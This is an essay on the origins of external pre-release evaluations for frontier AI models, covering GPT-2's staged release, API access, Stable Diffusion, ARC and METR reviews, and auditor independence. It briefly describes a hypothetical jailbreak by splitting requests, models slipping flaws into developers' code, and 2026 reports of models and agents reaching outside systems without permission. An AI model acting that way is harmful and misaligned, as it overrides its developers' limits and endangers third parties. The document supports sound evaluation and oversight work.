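# Origins of the idea that frontier AI models should pass external evaluations before release

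## What the claim says and what it assumes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2022, researchers, companies and legislators have discussed a proposal that these models pass external evaluations before release. People outside the company that built a model would test it for abilities that could cause severe harm, and the company would launch it only if the results were acceptable. In the best-known early example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. Outside testing has since spread, mostly by private agreement. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from late September 2026, no law requires third-party evaluations, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends them.

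The proposal fits into one sentence, which makes it easy to miss that it has four elements:

1. The test comes before release.
2. Outsiders take part.
3. The testers look for dangerous capabilities.
4. The model must pass.

A developer can adopt any of the first three without the others. Many companies test their products in-house before launch, and academics often test models that are already on sale. Most early tests of language models had nothing to do with catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists their usual subjects as gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. The paper proposes adding tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capabilities it covers include breaking into computer networks, helping to build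 weapons, manipulating people, and a model's ability to obtain resources and run copies of itself.

Passing is the most demanding element. It requires a threshold, meaning a result set in advance at which someone must act or stop, and a person or body able to delay the launch. Without those, outsiders can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and record alarming results, and the launch can still go ahead on schedule.

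### How developers build a language model, and where a test can come in

A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. The developer first collects text from across the internet and filters it. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word billions or trillions of times, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

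The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task or behaviour. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind those people prefer. They also train the model to decline harmful requests at this stage. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as they want, then build a product around it, with a chat window, web access, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. (GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several.) Finally, the developer releases the model, either by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send in requests, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

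Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests all along this path. Before a large training run, developers can test smaller models and try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. During the run, they can test intermediate copies. After pre-training, testers have a reason to examine the base model as well as the finished one, because a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out. They can test the finished model with and without its tools and filters. Developers may also need to test a model before using it inside the company, because a model that writes code for its own developer might slip flaws into that code.

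Testing after release matters too, because users find things that developers miss. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Developers also update models after release, and an update can add abilities.

So a test "before release" happens in one of several possible testing periods, usually between the end of fine-tuning and the launch, and that period can be short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the public release in 2026. The two sides had agreed on five.

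### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Writers in this debate often use "evaluation", "red teaming" and "audit" interchangeably. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it normally does so. Shevlane and colleagues pair it with "alignment evaluation", which tests whether the model is inclined to do harm. Red teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by taking an attacker's point of view. An audit is an assessment against a stated standard by a party with defined access, duties and independence.

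Suppose a company has built a model called Heron and wants to know whether it could help criminals break into computer networks.

Testers give Heron 200 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and it solves 62, for a benchmark score of 31 percent. Other people can repeat the test and compare Heron with last year's model. But they can't tell from the score alone whether 31 percent is a lot or whether the company should launch Heron.

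A red teamer instead poses as a thief who wants to get into a hospital's network, and Heron refuses to help. She then splits the job into small, innocent-looking requests, and on the ninth attempt she gets working attack code. One success is enough to prove that Heron can write such code and that its safeguards can be bypassed. If she had failed, the company would have learned much less, because a more patient attacker might still succeed.

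An audit needs a written standard. Say the company has promised to launch only if Heron solves fewer than 40 percent of the exercises, and only if outside red teamers spend ten working days trying to get attack code out of it and fail. The auditor reads the test logs, interviews staff and reruns the exercises. She finds that the 31 percent score belongs to an earlier version of Heron, that the launch version scores 38, and that the red team succeeded despite having only five days. Heron meets the condition on the score but not the one on safeguards, so the company cannot launch it without breaking its promise.

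Part of the auditor's work here was to check the claim that Heron scored 31 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification and observes that outside testers of AI still do little of it. One reason it gives is that developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify.

Shevlane and colleagues used "audit" more loosely in 2023. They defined an external model audit as an evaluation by an independent auditor that helps to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, and they cited ARC's work in connection with such audits. Under this definition, an auditor must be independent but does not need a written standard. This matters because an auditor without a standard can report what a model did but cannot say that it passed.

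### What makes a model "frontier"

The 2023 policy papers defined the frontier by capability. Shevlane and colleagues applied the term to models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the definition. It defines frontier models as highly capable "foundation models" (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. In practice the two definitions cover mostly the same models, because Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume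 that the next generation of leading models might qualify. Both definitions exclude a program that only designs toxic molecules, however dangerous it is.

It is hard to base a legal duty to test models on their capabilities. If the duty applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, someone has to test a model to find out whether the duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, and some of them preferred a definition that did not mention danger.

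Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The American executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which 10,000 such chips would take about a year to reach at that speed. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

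Heim and Koessler give several reasons why this number suits regulators. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Finally, cost rises with compute, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone.

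Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, and improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations would then help determine which safeguards a model needs.

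### The argument in four premises

The case for external evaluation before release rests on four premises:

1. New models can gain harmful abilities that their makers did not foresee.
2. Tests can reveal these abilities in time.
3. A developer should not be the only judge of its own product.
4. A bad result should change what happens next.

Anderljung and colleagues called the problem behind the first premise the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can seem to emerge suddenly. Their examples are harmless, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The worry is that skill in designing a pathogen might emerge the same way in a model built for office work.

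In the second premise, "in time" means early enough for someone to act. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, that is before publication. It may be well before launch if the model might be stolen or the developer's own staff will use it.

Brundage and colleagues give two separate grounds for the third premise. The first is that a company's staff can fall into groupthink and may lack expertise in, say, biological weapons, so outsiders notice things the staff miss. The second is that a company that has spent heavily on a model and has competitors close behind will find it hard to decide that the model is too risky to sell. The difference matters for institutional design, because a friendly expert on contract can supply missing knowledge, but a conflict of interest calls for somebody the company can't overrule or replace.

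The fourth premise covers a wide range of possible responses, which for Shevlane and colleagues included delaying a training run, changing the training method, restricting who may use the model, and not deploying it.

The claim depends on each premise. Without the first, there is little reason to search a new model for dangers that nobody deliberately built in. Without the second, worry about hidden abilities becomes a reason to restrict or stop development, since no test result could give reassurance. Someone who rejects only the third will be satisfied with good testing inside the company, while someone who rejects only the fourth will want outsiders to test and publish their results but leave the release decision to the developer. The premises don't specify whether the developer, the evaluator or a government should act on a bad result, and the licensing and reporting proposals of 2023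 differed on this.

### Timeline, 2019 to October 2023

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and at first withholds the full version, citing the risk of misuse.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3, to which it later gives access through its own servers instead of publishing the weights.
- **2022:** ARC begins the evaluation team that becomes known as ARC Evals, and in late 2023 becomes the separate nonprofit METR.
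- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches GPT-4 and publishes an account of its risks and tests that mentions ARC's trial.
- **16 May 2023:** A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI, at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licensing.
- **May 2023:** Shevlane and colleagues, among them staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, publish their case for testing models for extreme risks.
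- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, reporting requirements and possibly licences for frontier models.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external testing before release.
- **September 2023:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for AI legislation that includes licensing by an independent body.
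- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers to report red-teaming results for models above 10²⁶ operations.

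## Before release: how launching a model became a decision to be justified

A test before release is only worth running if the developer might delay the release, change its form, or cancel it. In early 2019, few AI researchers saw publication as a decision with those options. Labs routinely shared their code and trained models along with their papers, and a lab that withheld a model was expected to explain why.

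### GPT-2 in four instalments

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model and explained why in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a prompt for a page or more, often coherently. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but also kept back the training data and training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build something similar, so it hoped only to give the field time to discuss what labs should publish.

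OpenAI's February announcement did not lay out any later stages. In May, OpenAI released a second, larger version and called the approach "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models with time to study the effects of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, lists the model sizes and release months.

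| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did and said |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Judged the risk far lower than that of the full model, and thought many others could already train a similar one; published sample outputs from all four sizes to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | Published early findings from outside partners and a template contract for sharing models |
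| November | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse and only a small gain in how convincing the text was |

From May, OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure connection for generating text. Four institutions took part, including the University of Oregon, which developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned on a specialised subject. A centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology.

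Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University measured how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported that 72 percent of readers in one early group judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A later survey compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale, and the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

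In August OpenAI took the first Cornell result as a reason for more caution about releasing language models. In November it took the second as a reason to release the full model, which scored barely higher than the version already public. Both readings are defensible, because the first concerned how convincing the text was and the second how much the next release would add. But OpenAI had not decided in advance what result would stop a release. In August it had called it plausible that a partner's finding could change its plans, so partners could influence the decision but not block it. OpenAI handled detection similarly. It had estimated that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, but it released the model along with a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time.

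By then, holding GPT-2 back protected very little, because more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, while students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

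Many researchers thought the whole exercise was overblown. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of angling for media attention. One of them, Matt Gardner, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Another, Zachary Lipton, called the technology unremarkable, as IEEE Spectrum recounted. When the full model came out on 5 November, The Next Web headlined its story *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*

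The critics were probably right about the immediate danger. For nine months OpenAI watched forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2, and it found no sign that anyone there had the skill to do much. It suspected that press coverage of its warning had prompted the discussion. This is weaker evidence about the full model, which the public did not have, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. It is harder to say whether OpenAI wanted the publicity. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, wrote on Twitter the next day that part of the point was to start a conversation about how to assess the risk of a system whose abilities are known only through testing, and he asked "who does this?"

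An early proposal came from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report. It recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choosing who gets early access. If the developer chooses, people may suspect that auditors who publish unflattering results will lose their access. OpenAI had picked the partners who advised it in the months between releases.

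### Access that a developer can withdraw

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answer. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

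OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but it expanded access to GPT-3 by customer, starting with a private trial. It reviewed each customer's application before it went live, considering factors such as how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI reserved the right to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. By March 2022, when it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, it had grown confident enough in its monitoring to drop the waiting list.

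The power to withdraw access proved useful. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. But withdrawal comes after at least some of the misuse, works only on misuse that the company notices, and leaves the decision with the company. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that more open models are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control, while closed ones concentrate power in a few rich firms.

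An API weakens one argument for strict testing before release, because a developer that has missed a problem can still withdraw the model. It also makes such testing more practical, since the developer can give testers access without handing over the model, then widen the group in steps.

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations titled *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended "comprehensive model evaluation to properly assess limitations", along with reducing bias in the training data and learning from human feedback. They also wanted developers to document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure computer code. They did not call for outside testers, name a result that should stop a launch, or specify when the evaluation should happen. The clearest pre-launch check was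 on customers' applications, each of which a provider might approve before it went live.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support, so the recommendations fairly reflect what leading companies would endorse in public at the time. Some companies did more in practice. OpenAI was already running safety evaluations before deployment, invited outsiders to test its image generator DALL-E 2 that year, and later spent months testing GPT-4 before launching it.

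### Stable Diffusion and the release that nobody could undo

Less than three months after those recommendations, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. This release also began in stages, with researchers able to apply for the weights first. Just over a thousand had access by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The article also reported objections that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the model first became available on hosted servers.

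On 22 August 2022, Stability AI publicly released the weights of Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing", and anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that it had used what it learned from a trial with early users to make the release safe. It added a classifier that removed some undesirable images by default, though users could adjust the settings. The licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically.

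Once the weights were public, Stability AI could publish a warning or a safer version, but the old version would stay on every computer that held a copy. Tests before an open release therefore have to cover more than tests of a model behind an API. OpenAI argued in 2024 that testers should try the changes a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning, because that user can remove the safeguards and train the model further.

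Open release also helps testing. Researchers who have the weights can study a model more thoroughly than customers who can only send it questions, and they don't need the developer's permission. But their findings come too late to prevent the release.

### When to test

The points at which Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests differ in what testers can examine and in what a bad result can still prevent.

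| Time of the test | What testers can examine | What a bad result can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or smaller models, and forecasts based on them | The creation of the model, and so any theft of it |
| Before internal use | The trained model, perhaps unfinished | Misuse by staff, and damage the model does while working for them |
| Before public release | The finished model, with and without safeguards | Misuse by customers or by people who download it |
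| After release | What people actually do with it | Further harm, if the developer can still restrict access |

The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the hacking tests, finishes training it in March, lets its own engineers use it from April, books outside testers for June and plans to launch in July. In May an engineer uses Heron to break into a rival company's network. The testers find the hacking ability in June, and the developer cancels the launch. The developer has followed a rule requiring external evaluation before release, but the rule didn't protect the rival. A test in late March could have helped if the developer had then restricted its own staff's use of Heron. If a thief had copied the weights in March instead, even that test would have come too late, and only good security or a decision not to train Heron would have prevented the harm.

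Within months of the GPT-4 trial, Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, said in the June 2023 interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that a lab should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before deploying one. Her reason was that use inside the lab or by early customers "could be almost as risky as deployment to everyone". She wanted developers to scale up in fairly small steps with a check at each, rather than multiply training compute by a hundred at once. She would also let a lab go ahead if it disclosed another convincing argument that the next model would be safe.

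Under Barnes's scheme, testers examine the current model to decide whether the developer may build the next one. This works only if abilities grow gradually enough for a safe result today to be evidence about a model one step larger. The scheme uses small steps to make this more likely. But if abilities can appear suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues feared, a safe result from the old model is weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

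METR, the organisation that Barnes's team became, later developed the argument. Cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so before anyone sells it. METR described three ways this could happen: someone steals the weights, an employee misuses the model, or the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, perhaps while they are still training it. Secrecy makes all three worse, because the public may not know that the model exists. METR wanted developers at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also called for better forecasts, tighter security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure. In 2026 developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems without permission during training and testing,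 so the danger can start before internal use, and the tests for it also need containment.

METR called testing before release probably necessary but insufficient by itself. The case for earlier tests is strong for harms that require only the model's weights or access inside the company, but weaker for harms that depend on millions of users, because testing an unfinished model reveals little about them.

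### What only use reveals

Some people think the emphasis should shift to what happens after release, and OpenAI's account of its first two years with the API is good evidence for them. The company had worried most about propaganda campaigns, and it limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier campaigns had relied on long texts. A trial later showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI also caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 in ways it had not foreseen or had thought would be rare, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Standard academic tests did not match the misuse it saw. OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its examples are easier to believe because they are specific and partly embarrassing.

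They are also all harms that a developer can tolerate while learning from them. Each spam message does limited damage, there are many to study, and the developer can change the rules the next day. None of this holds for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where the first clear evidence from use might be an outbreak. A developer that has published its model's weights also can't stop the misuse it learns about.

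So the two kinds of testing mostly find different things. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI said it wants both to learn from use and to assess risks before deployment. Solaiman likewise argued for audits before and after deployment, because some effects do not show up beforehand. But she added that after deployment it can be hard to trace a harm back to the system that caused it.

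## By outsiders: who counts as an independent tester

The idea of an external evaluator for frontier models draws on academic audits of AI products already on the market and on AI developers' policy papers about how to make their own safety claims believable. The audits began years before developers started inviting outsiders in, and academics usually did them without asking the companies. The academics came to want auditors whom the company had not chosen, but developers mostly chose their own.

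### Audits without an invitation

The best-known uninvited audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify photographed faces as male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type on a scale from dermatology, then ran the photographs through each company's public service.

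| Company | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Any of these companies could have truthfully advertised about 90 percent accuracy. The failures became visible only because outsiders chose which groups to compare.

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The difference fits well with the explanation that bad publicity caused the improvement, though it doesn't prove it.

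Buolamwini and Gebru needed no permission because anyone could use the products. Nobody can audit an unreleased model this way, and a company can obstruct audits of even a publicly available service. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues distinguished auditors whom a company employs or hires from third parties with no obligations to it, and argued that policy had neglected the third parties. A hired auditor has an incentive to keep the client, who can limit what the audit examines. After looking at how other fields handle audits, they proposed legally protected access for auditors, a body to accredit and oversee them, and a national incident reporting system to help them decide where to look.

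The best evidence against letting companies choose their own auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The new auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution. An AI evaluator who wants to be hired again faces the same pressure as the original auditors. But the result doesn't carry over entirely to AI, because the auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit to check against and an instrument to measure with, and an evaluator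 looking for dangerous capabilities often has neither.

### Outsiders the developer invites

The developers' side of the story starts with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from universities, nonprofits and companies, several of them at OpenAI. AI companies had published many ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. A company that took costly precautions could not prove it, and its competitors could not be sure that they would be safe in doing the same. The report therefore looked for ways to make claims about AI systems verifiable. Three of its ten proposals concern outside scrutiny:

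- **Third-party audits.** An auditor would get secure access to private information and check a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The authors recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund this.
- **Red teams.** Developers would run exercises to find risks they had not thought of, and share their methods.
- **Bounties.** Developers would pay members of the public who reported bias or safety problems, as software companies already pay people who report security flaws.

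The audit proposal was the most tentative of the three, perhaps because it required the most from developers. Red teaming needed no new institution, and it was the proposal OpenAI adopted for DALL-E 2.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in February 2022, about two months before it opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users. According to the system card, OpenAI's published account of the system's risks, the experts could advise OpenAI and talk to one another in a shared chat channel, use the preview website themselves, or write prompts for OpenAI to run in bulk with the prompt filters off. Some had less access than others, for competitive reasons. OpenAI offered to pay them all and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

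OpenAI credited the red team's work with informing changes to its filters, extra monitoring, and the decision to limit the first release to trusted users. But Maarten Sap, a researcher on the red team, told Wired in May 2022 that the group had found enough risks that perhaps the system should not generate people or photorealistic images at all. OpenAI released the system with both abilities, but at first told users not to share photorealistic faces. The system card noted that taking part in the red team did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans.

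Anthropic's study of the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), described a very different exercise, also called red teaming. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers through online job platforms and paid them to try to get its language models to say something harmful. They made 38,961 attempts against models of three sizes and four types. Among the models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The DALL-E 2 exercise could not have produced a comparison like this, which takes thousands of similar attempts.

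The crowdworkers, however, had no special knowledge, so one of them might get a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical without being able to tell whether the instructions would work. Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers could at least examine the evidence themselves. In both exercises the testers came from outside, but the developer chose them, paid them and decided what to do with their findings.

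### Five things to check

A tester's independence is hard to judge in general, but it depends on who selects the tester, who pays, what access the tester gets, who may publish, and who sees the full findings. Anyone can check these facts if the parties disclose them. The typical arrangements differ a lot between types of tester.

| | Contracted expert | Nonprofit under a confidentiality agreement | Government institute | Statutory auditor |
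|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the tester?** | The developer | The developer, though the nonprofit can refuse | The government, if the developer agrees | A regulator, or the company under legal rules |
| **Who pays?** | The developer | Often donors, with free model use from the developer | Taxpayers | Usually the company, directly or through a levy |
| **What access?** | Whatever the developer thinks the task needs | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Whatever the law requires |
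| **Who may publish?** | Usually the developer | The nonprofit, often after the developer's review | The government, often only in part | Whoever the law names |
| **Who sees everything?** | The developer | The developer, and the nonprofit within its access | The developer and the government | The company and usually the regulator |

ARC, which tested GPT-4 with access that OpenAI granted, belongs in the second column. A nonprofit like ARC can turn down bad terms, but then it doesn't get access to the model.

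A government institute has no product to sell and can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and hackers. Britain has had one, the AI Security Institute, since November 2023. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which include some manual work, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with full expert red teaming and sometimes studies of human volunteers, can take several weeks. Yet the institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research each got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. By the institute's estimates, that is enough time only for the lightest tier. The institute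 also considered the science too young for its results to certify a model as safe.

Statutory auditors for frontier models are still mostly an idea, but finance has long used them. Listed companies must by law hire an auditor, but they normally choose and pay the firm themselves. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, and also earned large consulting fees from it. The US Congress then created a board to inspect audit firms and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. A law that requires an auditor therefore doesn't make the auditor independent unless it also addresses who chooses and pays the auditor.

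### Why the developer should not judge alone

Hardly anyone proposes that outsiders replace a developer's own testers, who know the model best and have the most time with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that third-party assessors can complement internal work by confirming that the developer's tests and reasoning hold up, testing the same safety claims with their own methods, or supplying skills and staff that the developer lacks. The forum leaves the timing and depth of these assessments to the developer. That is reasonable when the developer needs outside expertise, such as a virologist's, but strange when assessors are checking the developer's own conclusions.

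Outside confirmation can be useful even when nobody suspects bad faith. METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report with access to a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This was a difference of judgement, and METR may be wrong, but without the review the public would have had only Anthropic's reading.

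If outsiders test a model badly, the developer can still mention them in its launch announcement, and readers may be more reassured than they should be. Charnock and colleagues worry about such false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous capability. A developer that gives evaluators four days and a narrow task may leave the public worse informed than if it had admitted that no outsider had properly tested the model.

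### Objections to letting outsiders in

Developers have real security reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers access to the whole model and lets them fine-tune it. Each step up helps testers find hidden capabilities but also creates new dangers. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A tester who can study the safety filters learns how to get around them, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

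They reply that other industries already manage such risks. Companies can give auditors temporary accounts that expire, log everything they open, limit their access to what the task requires, and show sensitive documents only in a supervised room. A developer can also let testers run some white-box analyses through an API without handing over the weights. The argument is convincing for most leaks, but it rests on analogy, and some of the technical tools are not ready for large models. The paper also suggests matching access to the stakes, with black-box tests for a minor update and white-box tests for a large gain in capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

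Trade secrets are a harder problem, because letting an evaluator see a secret in a supervised room doesn't settle whether the public may read about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk that METR was worried about.

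He has a point, but it also means readers must trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. That is still an improvement if METR is independent, so the terms of its independence matter more as more is redacted.

Expertise is scarce too. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, said that people with the right skills will probably have had contact with the developers. METR disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Requiring evaluators to have no ties would exclude many of the most competent. A more workable rule is to disclose ties, keep people with serious conflicts off a project, and use several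 evaluators whose ties differ.

Evaluators worry most about depending on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Some testers share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator can protect itself a little by taking no money from developers and publishing its terms, but it cannot make a developer invite it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be, which would remove the developer's power to refuse.

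### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, two leading developers promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

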